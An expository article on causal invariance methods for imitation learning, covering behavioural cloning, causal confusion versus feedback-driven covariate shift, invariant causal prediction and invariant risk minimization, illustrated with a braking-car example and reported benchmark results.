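# Causal invariance methods for imitation policies that generalize across environments

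## Copying an expert and moving the copy to a new environment

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a computer learns how to act from recordings of an expert. It produces an imitation policy, a rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. The approach is appealing when people can show the right behaviour more easily than they can write it down. Driving is a common example, because competent drivers constantly trade off speed, comfort and safety, but few could say in what proportions.

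The recordings come from particular places, but the policy usually has to work in others. *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies* (Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2023) considers a clinical guideline learned from doctors' past decisions and then used in a hospital outside the original data. Nobody can try out treatments there just to see what happens, so the guideline has to work from the start. It may fail if it relies on a pattern specific to the original hospitals. Causal invariance methods try to prevent this by comparing demonstrations from several environments and keeping only the features whose relation to the expert's actions is the same in all of them, in the hope that it will also be the same in the next environment.

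### Policies, copies and inferred rewards

For an experienced driver on a city street, the *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, such as the car's position and speed, a pedestrian stepping off the kerb, and the grip of the road. The *observation* is the information about the state that the decision-maker receives, such as the image from a camera behind the windscreen. The *action* is what the driver does with the wheel and pedals. The *dynamics* are the rule that determines the next state from the current state and action, including how much a given pressure on the brake slows the car. A *reward* is a number that scores each step, for example positive for progress along the route and large and negative for a collision. A *policy* assigns a probability to each possible action, given an observation.

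Researchers usually model these pieces as a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. An *environment* is one setting in which people collect demonstrations or use a policy, with its own distribution of observations and possibly its own dynamics. Bica and colleagues write it as a tuple $(\mathcal{X}, \mathcal{A}, T, r, \gamma)$ of the observations, the actions, the dynamics, the reward, and a discount factor that makes distant rewards count for less than near ones. In imitation learning, the learner does not observe $r$ and has only the record of what the expert observed and did.

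The simplest way to use that record is behavioural cloning, which is ordinary supervised learning: train a model to predict the expert's action from the observation. With $N$ recorded frames, where $x_i$ is the observation in frame $i$ and $a_i$ is the expert's action, the usual training loss is the average negative log-likelihood:

$$L(\pi) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi(a_i \mid x_i)$$

If the driver braked in some frame, a policy that gave braking a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.11 for that frame, while a policy that gave it 0.01 has a loss of about 4.6. The loss therefore penalizes confident mistakes heavily. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) interprets minimizing this loss as maximum likelihood estimation, in which training picks the policy that makes the recorded trajectories most probable. *Pooled training* minimizes average error over all the data merged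 together, which statisticians call empirical risk minimization (ERM). The loss formula does not include the reward, the dynamics, or the driver's reason for braking, so any feature that helps predict the action lowers the loss, regardless of why it helps.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses the same recordings to infer a reward that the expert's behaviour seems to maximize. Ng and Russell (2000) set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, and Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the idea to tasks such as driving, where the trade-offs are hard to write down. They treated the unknown reward as a weighted sum of known features, which for a driver might be progress, distance from other cars and harshness of braking. The learner has to find the weights, and reinforcement learning can then search for a policy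 that maximizes the resulting reward. Ng and Russell stressed that many rewards fit the same behaviour. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because every policy maximizes it.

### Three ways a new environment can differ

A new environment can differ from the training environments in its irrelevant features, dynamics or goal. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes a similar distinction for a self-driving car, where weather and lighting change what the car observes, the road surface changes how it moves, and the journey changes what counts as success.

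A change in irrelevant features, such as new scenery behind the road or a different camera angle, doesn't affect anything the expert's decision depends on. It can still be hard for a copy to handle. When the camera moves, the pedestrian lands on different pixels, so the relevant information moves along with the irrelevant. Nakura, Krishna and colleagues (2026) report in *An Empirical Study on What Matters for Viewpoint-Generalizable Policies* that robot policies which map pixels to actions still degrade sharply when the viewpoint shifts. Randomizing camera positions during training did not fully solve the problem. In their simulated cabinet-opening task, a policy that received the camera's geometry as an extra input opened the door 63.6% as far as the expert did when the cameras were fixed, but only 39.5% as far when they were randomized. A policy that located everything relative to the robot's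 base dropped only from 69.1% to 64.4%.

Ice on the road changes the dynamics. The street may look the same and the destination may be the same, but braking slows the car less. From 50 kilometres an hour, a car that stops in about 14 metres on dry asphalt can need nearly 100 on ice. A good driver therefore brakes much earlier, so the right action at a given distance from the pedestrian is no longer the one in the recordings.

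The goal changes when the car has a new destination, or when it carries a patient who must not be jolted and the driver trades speed for smoothness. The road and car behave as before, but the old demonstrations show a different task. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses "task generalisation" when only the reward changes and "dynamics generalisation" when only the dynamics change.

Real moves tend to combine these changes. A robot moved from a simulator to a laboratory encounters new images and new physics, but usually has the same goal. New patients differ both in what doctors can measure about them and in how they respond to treatment. Distinguishing the three changes is still useful because a method that handles one may not help with another.

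Researchers also judge success in a new environment in two ways. Bica and colleagues aim for a low worst-case imitation risk, $\max_{e} R^{e}(\pi)$, where $R^{e}$ measures how far the policy departs from the expert in environment $e$. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how much of the expert's true reward the learner forgoes under the least favourable dynamics. A policy can agree with the expert in 99 frames out of 100 and still crash in the last one, so close agreement does not guarantee high reward.

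### Causes, interventions and spurious cues

Identifying irrelevant features requires knowing what the expert's action depends on, which causal graphs represent. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), an arrow from one variable to another means that the first is a direct cause, or parent, of the second. Changing the first can change the second even when everything else in the graph stays fixed. The causal parents of the action are therefore the variables that directly determine what the expert does.

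de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give an example that has become standard. A car has a light on its dashboard that comes on whenever the driver brakes, and the camera that records the demonstrations can see the light. Stripped down, the graph looks like this:

```
pedestrian (a moment ago) --> braking (a moment ago) --> light (now)
        |
        v
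pedestrian (now) --> braking (now)
```

The light and the driver's present braking go together in the data because the pedestrian who made the driver brake a moment ago is usually still in the road, but no arrow runs from the light to the braking. The light is a *spurious cue*, a feature that predicts the expert's action in the training data without causing it.

An *intervention* separates the two kinds of predictor. To intervene on a variable is to set its value from outside, overriding whatever normally determines it, which amounts to erasing the arrows that point into it. Suppose the driver brakes in 10% of all frames, but in 95% of the frames in which the light is on. Now somebody wires the light to a switch and turns it on at random moments. The driver takes no notice and goes on braking in about 10% of frames. In symbols, with $do(\cdot)$ marking the intervention:

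$$P(\text{brake} \mid \text{light on}) = 0.95, \qquad P(\text{brake} \mid do(\text{light on})) = 0.10$$

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* gives an older example with the same structure. A falling barometer precedes a storm because low pressure causes both, and changing the barometer's reading by hand does not cause a storm.

De Haan and colleagues describe two hypothetical neural networks trained to copy the same driver, one that sees the whole image and one with the dashboard masked out. Both fit the recordings well. On the road, the masked network drives properly, but the other does not, because it has learned to brake only when a dashboard light is on. That light comes on only when the car brakes, so the network never starts braking. Testing on held-out recordings would not reveal the fault, because the expert is driving in those and the light still predicts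 the braking. The example illustrates the problem clearly, but experiments are needed to determine how often copied policies fail in this way.

A learner that has only recordings cannot switch the light on or off itself, but recordings from several environments can sometimes substitute for that experiment. If some of the demonstrations come from cars with a burnt-out bulb, the pedestrian predicts braking in every car, while the light does not predict it in those cars. This comparison is impossible if every car in the data has a working bulb. The pedestrian is an *invariant feature*, one whose relation to the expert's action is the same in every environment considered. Bica and colleagues build this invariance into their assumptions by requiring each training environment to amount to an intervention on something other than the causal parents of the action. Invariant risk minimization (IRM),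 a general technique for finding one predictor that is optimal in every training environment at once, turns the comparison between environments into a training objective.

### Why a reward is supposed to travel better

Suppose the comparison succeeds, and the cloned policy responds to the pedestrian and not to the light. If the road then freezes, the policy will still brake at the distance that suited dry asphalt, because it learned that distance from the recordings and does not represent the purpose of braking. A reward that penalizes collisions does not need to change. Reinforcement learning can optimize it under the icy dynamics and produce a policy that brakes earlier, even if no expert ever demonstrated driving on ice.

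The usual argument for inferring rewards is that they transfer to new environments better than policies do, and it goes back to the start of the field. Ng and Russell called the reward "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) says that even a slight change in the dynamics can make a learned policy unusable, with no straightforward way to repair it. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) describes the policy as the "less portable representation".

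Optimizing the old reward in a new environment requires a simulator of that environment, a model of its dynamics, or permission to practise in it, whereas a cloned policy runs as it is. The hospital that cannot experiment on patients may have none of the three. The old reward also doesn't help when the goal has changed.

The learner may also infer the wrong reward. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that many rewards fit the same optimal policy, so an inferred reward may lead to the wrong behaviour under new dynamics. According to Villin and colleagues, demonstrations from a single environment leave part of the reward undetermined, but demonstrations from as few as two environments can determine it if their dynamics differ enough. In *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*,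 Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024) show that pooling demonstrations from different experts can introduce spurious correlations into the reward itself. The claim that rewards transfer across environments therefore applies to rewards that have been inferred correctly and that the learner has the means to optimize.

Researchers disagree about what an imitation policy needs to work in a new environment. The work of Bica and colleagues represents the view that invariance is enough: a policy that depends only on the expert's real reasons should work wherever those reasons still lead to the same actions. Fu and colleagues argue that rewards transfer better than policies, since new dynamics can call for actions that no demonstration contains. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) note that experts often act on things the imitator cannot observe, and argue that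 handling these hidden causes requires extra assumptions about the causal structure. Others think generalization comes from broad data. They can cite *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025), which traces the failures of large robot policies to a lack of variety in their training data. They can also cite Nastl and Hardt, who found in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* that predictors using every available feature beat predictors restricted to causal ones in all 16 of their tasks.

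## Whether copied policies fail through mistaken causes or through feedback

Invariance methods assume that a copied policy fails in a new setting because it relies on features that do not cause the expert's actions. De Haan and colleagues argued for this view with the example of the dashboard light, which the policy mistakes for a cause of braking. Other researchers blame the failures on feedback. A policy's actions affect what it observes next, so one small mistake can lead it into situations that the demonstrations barely cover, where it makes more mistakes. If feedback is the cause, comparing demonstrations from several environments may not prevent these failures.

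### When extra information makes a copy worse

De Haan and colleagues split the observation at time $t$ into features $X_1^t, \dots, X_n^t$ and combine the previous observation and action into a single variable, $Z^t = (X^{t-1}, A^{t-1})$. In their graph, $Z^t$ has an arrow to every present feature, but only some of the features have an arrow to the expert's present action $A^t$. The rest are spurious cues, which still predict the action because $Z^t$ influences both them and the real causes. This correlation holds while the expert is acting, but it may disappear when the policy takes over and its own actions enter $Z^t$. De Haan and colleagues call the resulting failure causal misidentification, though most later work uses the phrase from their title, causal confusion.

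"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" tested whether copied policies fail through mistaken causes by adding the expert's previous action as a cue in five standard tasks: MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley; Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. For each task, the paper trained two networks with the same architecture on the same demonstrations. One network received the cue, as an extra number in MountainCar and Hopper and as a small symbol drawn on the screen in the games. The other received random noise in place of the number in MountainCar and Hopper, and the original screen in the games. Both reached nearly zero error on held-out demonstrations. When the policies were run, the network with the cue either needed many more demonstrations to catch up or failed completely. In Pong, it earned less reward despite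 having the lower validation loss.

De Haan and colleagues reproduce figures from a driving study by Wang and colleagues, who did not plant a cue. The study compared two policies for driving in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, only one of which received the car's recent trajectory. That policy predicted held-out expert actions better, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.834 against 0.989, but it drove worse. It covered a distance of 144.92 against 268.95, needed 2.94 interventions against 1.30, and had 6.49 collisions against 3.38, although the collision counts varied a lot. This is good evidence that accuracy on recordings is a poor guide to driving, but it does not favour either diagnosis, since a feedback loop would produce the same pattern as a mistaken cause.

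### Searching for the right inputs

If the policy uses the wrong features, the remedy is to find the right ones. With $n$ features, each of which may or may not be a cause, there are $2^n$ possible subsets. De Haan and colleagues represent a subset as a mask $G$, a list of $n$ zeros and ones, and train a single network to cover all of them:

$$\pi_G(X) = f_\phi([X \odot G,\; G])$$

Each training step draws a random binary mask, sets the features it hides to zero, and trains the network to predict the expert's action from the remaining features. The network also receives the mask, so it can distinguish a hidden feature from one whose value is zero. After training, each mask defines a policy. For images, a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to summarize an image and reconstruct it, first compresses each frame into a few dozen numbers. Pong needed 30 numbers, which gives more than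 a billion possible masks.

The right mask cannot be identified from the recordings alone, because nearly all the masks may predict the expert's actions well. De Haan and colleagues therefore gather new evidence in one of two ways. With trial runs, they execute a masked policy for an episode, record the total reward, and fit a linear regression that gives each feature a weight. They then sample masks that favour the features with high weights, and repeat. With expert queries, they collect states by running the mixture of masked policies, ask the expert what to do in the states where the policies disagree most, and choose the mask whose policy best matches the answers.

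Trial runs identified the correct mask within tens of episodes on MountainCar and Hopper and recovered most of the lost reward. On Pong and UpNDown, the resulting policy matched one that used the same compressed images but had never seen the planted symbol. On Enduro, trial runs helped but did not close the gap. Expert queries improved the policies on MountainCar and Hopper and needed far fewer answers than DAgger, a method that repeatedly runs the learner and asks the expert to label the states it reaches. Expert queries were ineffective on the Atari games, and De Haan and colleagues suspect this is because agreement with the expert is an imperfect stand-in for reward.

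The method also needs features that separate causes from cues. Rotating the MountainCar inputs so that each one mixed causes with cues lowered the reward after 20 expert queries from −140 to −165.

In the experiment most relevant to invariance methods, de Haan and colleagues also tried to find the causes without any new evidence. A standard causal discovery test checks whether a feature still carries information about the action once $Z^t$ is known. In MountainCar, the planted cue shared 0.654 bits of information with the expert's action, and one of the true causes shared only 0.377. After accounting for $Z^t$, the figures dropped to 0.027 and 0.013, so the test would have rejected both as causes. Because MountainCar's physics is deterministic, the previous state and action already fix the car's present position, so the position adds no information even though the expert acts on it. De Haan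 and colleagues concluded that learners have to intervene. The hope behind invariance methods is that differences between environments can substitute for intervention.

### The case for feedback

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, reject the causal diagnosis. A confounder causes trouble when nobody has recorded it, but $Z^t$ consists of the previous observation and action, and the data contain both. In the experiments of de Haan and colleagues, they write, "we failed to find true confounders as all variables are observed". With everything recorded, the chance that the expert brakes given an observation is the same whether the observation arose naturally or somebody set it by hand:

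$$P(a_t \mid s_t) = P(a_t \mid do(s_t))$$

Here $s_t$ is the whole observation, including both the pedestrian and the light. Once the pedestrian is in view, the light adds no information, so the best predictor ignores it. Ordinary cloning will find that predictor if it has unlimited data and the data include every combination of pedestrian and light, a condition known as full support.

The dashboard example shows why real data can fall short. Suppose, as before, that the driver brakes in 10% of frames, and in 95% of the frames in which the light is on. In 1,000 frames, the light is on in 100, and the driver has just stopped braking in 5 of those. The driver must also start braking about 5 times while the light is still off. A policy that copies the light is therefore right in 990 frames. Only the other 10 distinguish it from a policy that watches the pedestrian, and a network with limited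 data or capacity may not get them right, though they are the frames that matter on the road. Spencer and colleagues describe this as prediction error that is concentrated in the wrong places and then leads to more error. They call the result *covariate shift*, meaning that the policy meets a different mix of observations from the expert, although the correct action for each observation stays the same.

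The cost of this shift has a well-known bound. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short derivation. Suppose a policy makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step of a task with $T$ steps, and assume the worst, that after its first mistake it never recovers. The first mistake comes at step $t$ with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$ and spoils the remaining $T-t+1$ steps. The expected loss is then

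$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(T-t+1) \;\le\; T^2\varepsilon$$

If a policy makes a mistake once in a thousand steps and never recovers, it loses about 4.9 steps on average in a 100-step task and about 18.8 in a 200-step task. Doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss. If each mistake affected only its own step, the average losses would be 0.1 and 0.2 steps.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* narrows the cases in which this quadratic growth applies. The error of cloning with the logarithmic loss grows only linearly in $T$ if the expert is deterministic, the learner's policy class includes the expert's policy, and the same parameters are used at every time step. For experts who act partly at random, quadratic growth remains unavoidable in the worst case.

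Spencer and colleagues divide imitation problems into three regimes. In the easy regime, the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly, so more data and a flexible enough network are enough. In the hard regime, the learner cannot represent the policy exactly and also reaches states the expert never visits. The recordings contain no examples of recovering from those states, so the learner needs an expert it can query.

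They call the middle case the Goldilocks regime. The learner still cannot match the expert exactly, but the expert visits every state that the learner reaches, even if only rarely. Let $C$ be the largest factor by which the learner visits any state more often than the expert does, and $u$ the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss. The loss of plain cloning is at most the smaller of $TCu\varepsilon$ and $T^2\varepsilon$. Their method, ALICE, runs the learner in a simulator to see which states it reaches and gives extra weight to the demonstrations from those states. This brings the loss down to the order of $T\varepsilon$ without querying the expert again, provided the estimated weights are accurate.

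They then measured the rewards plain cloning earned on common benchmarks, with and without the previous action as an input. Each policy learned from 25 expert trajectories.

| Task | Expert | Cloning | Cloning with previous action |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 ± 0 | 500 ± 0 | 500 ± 0 |
| Acrobot | −71.7 ± 11.5 | −78.4 ± 14.2 | −80.0 ± 18.0 |
| MountainCar | −99.6 ± 10.9 | −107.8 ± 16.4 | −105.4 ± 16.6 |
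| Reacher | −4.4 ± 1.3 | −4.9 ± 2.4 | −4.5 ± 1.4 |
| HalfCheetah | 4515 ± 111 | 4388 ± 495 | 4338 ± 792 |
| Walker2d | 5496 ± 89 | 5349 ± 634 | 4451 ± 1491 |
| Ant | 4186 ± 1081 | 3353 ± 1801 | 2919 ± 1968 |

Spencer and colleagues' direct comparison with de Haan and colleagues is on MountainCar, where including the previous action did no harm. They attribute the earlier failures to weaker optimization and a poor choice of network. On Walker2d and Ant, however, adding the previous action lowered the average reward by 17% and 13%, though the spread is so wide that this may be noise. They did not run the version with the previous action on Hopper or any Atari game, so their results do not address the most striking earlier failure, in Pong. Plain cloning also performed too well for ALICE to show an improvement, so the case for ALICE remains theoretical.

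### Removing the cue or training in the loop

On the narrow question of confounding, Spencer and colleagues are right about the planted-cue experiments, and a result in the appendix of de Haan and colleagues supports them. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) runs the policy during training and rewards it for producing trajectories that a classifier cannot tell apart from the expert's. On Hopper, GAIL learned about equally well with and without the planted cue, although it has no mechanism for identifying causes. A policy that copies its own last action soon produces trajectories unlike the expert's, and the training corrects it. GAIL needed about 1,500 episodes, whereas the mask search needed tens.

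The failure in Hopper can therefore be fixed either by hiding the cue or by letting the policy experience the consequences of its own actions during training. This suggests that the failure needs both a misleading cue and a learner that acts on its own output. If so, the two camps are describing parts of one mechanism, and the choice of fix depends in practice on which part is easier to remove.

Hiding cues does not stop every kind of drift. Tagor and colleagues gave a cloned policy only the inputs that a causal analysis had approved and ran it in simulated mazes. It reached 88.9% of the expert's success rate in a medium maze, 71.2% in a large one and 30.8% in a longer task with a humanoid robot. In the large maze it followed the expert's path at first, then drifted away and could not return. Tagor and colleagues also prove that giving some states more weight cannot repair a policy when an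 unrecorded variable has distorted the relation between observation and action. Spencer and colleagues concede that this would be a genuine causal fault. Tagor and colleagues conclude that hiding cues and reweighting states are complementary corrections.

Hiding cues can also throw away useful information. In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) study the "copycat problem", in which the imitator learns to repeat the expert's previous action. They expect it when the expert's actions change slowly and recent observations reveal the last action. In their example, a car is waiting at a red light. A policy that always repeats the previous action makes only one mistake in the whole recording, when the light turns green, but on the road it never starts moving.

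They tested this on six simulated robots whose velocities they hid from the imitator, so it needed at least two frames to infer them. In all six tasks, the imitator's next action was easier to predict from its past actions than the expert's was. On Hopper, the prediction error was 0.0011 for the imitator and 0.0086 for the expert. Yet the policy with two frames still got a higher reward than the policy with one in five of the six tasks, because the extra frame provided velocity information even though it also encouraged copying. Their remedy trains the policy against a second network that is trained to recover the previous action from the policy's internal features. The second network also receives the current action, so the policy has to discard only the information that the previous action adds to the current one. On Walker2d, this raised the reward from 592 to 1,296 using recordings alone,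 while DAgger reached 2,170 with 1,000 expert queries. A simpler version that discarded all information about the previous action was the weakest of their variants in four of the six tasks.

*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) shows how causal error and feedback can be the same mistake. In its simplest example, one of five levers is correct. The expert knows which, and the learner has to work it out from noisy feedback. Suppose the expert picks correctly 95% of the time and the feedback is wrong 30% of the time. If the learner pulls a lever at random and the feedback indicates that it was wrong, the probability that this lever is correct should fall from 20% to about 10%, by the paper's formulas. But a learner trained only on recordings has always seen the expert choose, so it treats its own random pull as the expert's choice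 and puts the probability at about 89%. It then pulls the same lever again and treats that pull as further evidence that the lever is correct.

The learner should treat its past actions as interventions, $do(a)$, and not as evidence of what the expert knew. In some settings, Swamy and colleagues found that the learner still performed at chance, succeeding one time in five, after 2,000 pulls. They argue that interaction with the environment is necessary and sufficient to prevent this, and they doubt that offline remedies like that of Wen and colleagues can offer strong guarantees.

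### A shortcut that more data does not remove

Spencer and colleagues trace the failure to limited data or limited models. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, describe a shortcut that, they argue, no amount of data removes. They start with a large robot model that is already in use and that they do not retrain. When it goes wrong, a human operator takes over. A small add-on network, the residual head, learns from these takeovers to output a correction, which the robot adds to the large model's action. If the large model proposes $a_b$ and the operator does $a_h$, the head has to learn the difference:

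$$\Delta^* = a_h - a_b$$

Guo and colleagues prove that showing the head the action it is supposed to correct turns the task into ordinary behavioural cloning. The head can cancel the large model's proposal by copying $-a_b$ from its input, which leaves it to learn the operator's entire action. For any training set, a solution to either problem converts into an equally good solution to the other.

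Their fix is to withhold $a_b$ and give the head only the size of the proposed movement. In a simulated task of placing a soft pad on a target, the large model alone succeeded 57.5% of the time. Adding the correction raised the success rate to 95.0%, but when the head also received $a_b$, the rate fell to 40.0%. The pad still covered more of the target on average with $a_b$ included than with the large model alone (50.9% against 39.3%).

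The theorem supports the causal diagnosis less than Guo and colleagues suggest. If the head cancelled $a_b$ and reproduced $a_h$ exactly, the robot would do what the operator does, which is a good outcome. The shortcut fails because, as they explain, a small head trained on a handful of takeovers cannot learn the operator's whole action from images. With more data, the shortcut would remain but become harmless. Spencer and colleagues said something similar in 2021. Also, $a_b$ is not a spurious cue in the usual sense, because the quantity that the head predicts is defined partly by $a_b$.

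The practical lesson still favours de Haan and colleagues. Removing one input worked within two hours of takeovers, a realistic amount for a robot on a factory floor, where unlimited data is unrealistic.

### What several environments add

Feedback failures are triggered when the policy takes over from the expert. No set of expert demonstrations contains this change, because the expert is in control in every environment. Collecting demonstrations in more environments can still help in two ways.

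Training in varied environments can expose a misleading cue only if the cue's relation to the action differs between those environments. Data from cars with burnt-out bulbs, for example, would expose the dashboard light. In the copycat problem, the relation may hardly differ, because cameras record many frames a second and the expert's last action predicts the next one almost perfectly in nearly any town.

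Some kinds of variation are much more informative than a change of town. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) varies the state in which each demonstration begins. In its version of CartPole, where the task is to balance a pole on a moving cart, a coloured square in the image shows the previous action. The algorithm keeps a feature of the first frame only if it depends on some part of the starting state that also affects the expert's early actions. It therefore keeps the pole's position but discards the square, since no action precedes the first frame. The policy was trained without rewards or expert queries and performed nearly as well as one trained with the square covered by hand. On Reacher, a simulated robot arm, a gap remained, probably because the algorithm could not fully separate the cue from the useful features.

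Varied demonstrations also cover more situations, which should help if feedback causes the failures. Demonstrations that begin with the car off-centre show how to get back to the middle of the lane. In Spencer and colleagues' terms, they lower $C$, even if the learner never compares environments. Crediting an invariance method with better results therefore requires comparing it with pooled training on the same varied data. It also requires letting the policy act, because a policy that copies the last action can score 99% on an expert's recordings from a town it has never seen.

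## How comparing environments separates stable cues from accidental ones

Adding pedestrians to a street changes how often a driver brakes, and removing the brake-light bulb changes what the camera records, but neither changes how the driver responds to a pedestrian. The relation between an outcome and its direct causes stays the same under interventions on any other variable, including those causes, as long as the mechanism that produces the outcome is left alone. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) calls this the modularity condition. Invariance methods use the principle in reverse, treating any relation that stays the same across environments as a candidate causal relation.

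### Testing every subset of features

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned the principle into a statistical procedure called invariant causal prediction. Let $Y^e$ be the outcome in environment $e$, here the expert's action, and let $X^e$ be the list of recorded features. The procedure assumes that some set $S^*$ of features determines the outcome in the same way everywhere:

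$$Y^e = g(X^e_{S^*}, \varepsilon^e)$$

The features may vary in any way between environments, but the function $g$ and the distribution of the noise $\varepsilon^e$ stay the same, and the noise is independent of the features in $S^*$. For imitation, this means that all the demonstrators react to the same things in the same way, which would be false if cautious drivers made the recordings in one town and aggressive drivers in another.

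The procedure takes each subset $S$ of the features and tests whether its relation to the outcome is the same in every environment. A fast version fits one linear regression to the pooled data and checks whether the prediction errors have the same mean and variance in each environment. The procedure then keeps only the features that belong to every subset that passes:

$$\hat{S} = \bigcap_{S \text{ passes}} S$$

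Suppose the demonstrations come from a busy town where all the brake lights work and a quiet town where they are all dead. The empty subset fails because drivers brake more often in the busy town. The light alone fails because an unlit light shows that the driver isn't braking in the busy town but gives no information in the quiet one. The pedestrian alone passes, and so do the pedestrian and the light together, since the light adds no information once the pedestrian is known. Only the pedestrian is in both passing subsets, so the procedure identifies the pedestrian as a cause.

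Taking the intersection also limits the risk of selecting a false cause. If each test wrongly rejects a truly invariant subset with probability at most $\alpha$, then $S^*$ passes with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Whenever $S^*$ passes, the intersection contains only members of $S^*$. The procedure therefore selects no false causes with probability at least $1-\alpha$, though it may miss true ones. With a single environment, the empty subset passes, so the procedure selects no causes. The empty subset also passes if two fleets of cars differ only in their bulbs, because drivers brake equally often in both. The procedure then cannot confirm the pedestrian as a cause, although the data can rule out the light.

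Peters and colleagues tested the procedure on 100 kinds of simulated linear system, with 1,000 data sets for each. It kept the rate of false causes to the intended 5%, while every rival method reached 40% or more in some systems. But it was best at recovering the exact set of causes in only 23 of the 100 systems, while a method that exploits non-Gaussian noise was best in 54.

The search also takes a lot of computation, because the number of subsets grows as fast as the number of masks in de Haan and colleagues' method. For a yeast data set with 6,170 genes, Peters and colleagues first picked ten candidate causes for each gene and then tested only subsets of up to three. With camera images, there is also no ready-made list of features to search, because no single pixel causes braking.

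### Learning the features instead of choosing them

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, replaced the search over subsets with a search over learned features. Their method, IRM, splits a model into a representation $\Phi$, which turns an observation into features, and a predictor $w$, which turns those features into an action. The notation $w \circ \Phi$ means applying $\Phi$ first and then $w$. $R^e(w \circ \Phi)$ is the model's average error in environment $e$, and $\mathcal{E}_{tr}$ is the set of training environments. IRM solves

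$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}$$

The outer level minimizes total error, much as pooled training does. The inner level requires $w$ to do at least as well as every alternative predictor $\bar{w}$ in each environment separately, so retraining the predictor on data from just one town should not improve it in that town. A representation that includes the brake light fails this requirement if the best weight for the light differs between towns.

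With squared error, the requirement means that the average action for given features must be the same in every environment. This is weaker than the assumption behind invariant causal prediction, because the amount of noise may vary between environments.

The two-level problem is hard to solve, since every candidate $\Phi$ requires a separate optimization for each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed a practical version, IRMv1, which looks for the $\Phi$ with the lowest value of

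$$L(\Phi) = \sum_{e} R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \sum_{e} D^e(\Phi)^2, \qquad D^e(\Phi) = \left.\frac{d}{dw}\, R^e(w\,\Phi)\right|_{w=1}$$

Here $\Phi$ outputs the predicted action directly, and $w$ is a number, fixed at 1, that multiplies the prediction. Both sums run over the training environments. The gradient $D^e(\Phi)$ measures how fast the error in environment $e$ would change if every prediction were scaled slightly up or down. If rescaling would reduce the error in some environment, $w = 1$ is not optimal there and the penalty $D^e(\Phi)^2$ is positive. The number $\lambda \geq 0$ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the error. With $\lambda = 0$, IRMv1 is pooled training with equal weight on each environment.

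*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) shows that the simplification can differ from true invariance even when the environments are varied enough.

### A worked braking example

The first example in the IRM paper has three variables, which can stand for a braking problem. $X_1$ is the severity of the hazard ahead, $Y$ is how hard the expert brakes, and $X_2$ is a sensor's reading of the brake light. Each is measured as a departure from its average:

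$$X_1 \leftarrow \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2), \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2), \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + \mathcal{N}(0, 1)$$

$\mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$ is Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. The variance is 10 in the first town and 20 in the second, where hazards vary more and drivers respond to them less consistently. The sensor is equally accurate in both towns. The braking example and most of the numbers below are not in the paper, but follow from its equations.

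The expert's real rule gives the hazard a weight of 1 and the light a weight of 0. However, the light is a much more precise guide to the braking, with an error variance of only 1. Arjovsky and colleagues show that least squares gives the hazard a weight of $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ and the light $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$. These weights are $1/11$ and $10/11$ in the first town, and $1/21$ and $20/21$ in the second. Pooling equal amounts of data from both towns is equivalent to setting $\sigma^2 = 15$, so the pooled rule is

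$$\hat{Y} = \tfrac{1}{16} X_1 + \tfrac{15}{16} X_2$$

$N$ is the noise in the driver's braking and $M$ is the noise in the sensor. The pooled rule misses the true action by $\frac{1}{16}N - \frac{15}{16}M$, so its average squared error is $(\sigma^2 + 225)/256$, or 0.92 in the first town and 0.96 in the second. The causal rule misses by $N$, so its average squared errors are 10 and 20. On the training data alone, the pooled rule's error is less than a tenth of the causal rule's.

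Counting one town more heavily than the other does not help. Any mixture of the two has an average variance between 10 and 20, so the light still gets a weight between 0.91 and 0.95. Arjovsky and colleagues show that minimizing the error in the worst training environment also amounts to reweighting the environments in this way.

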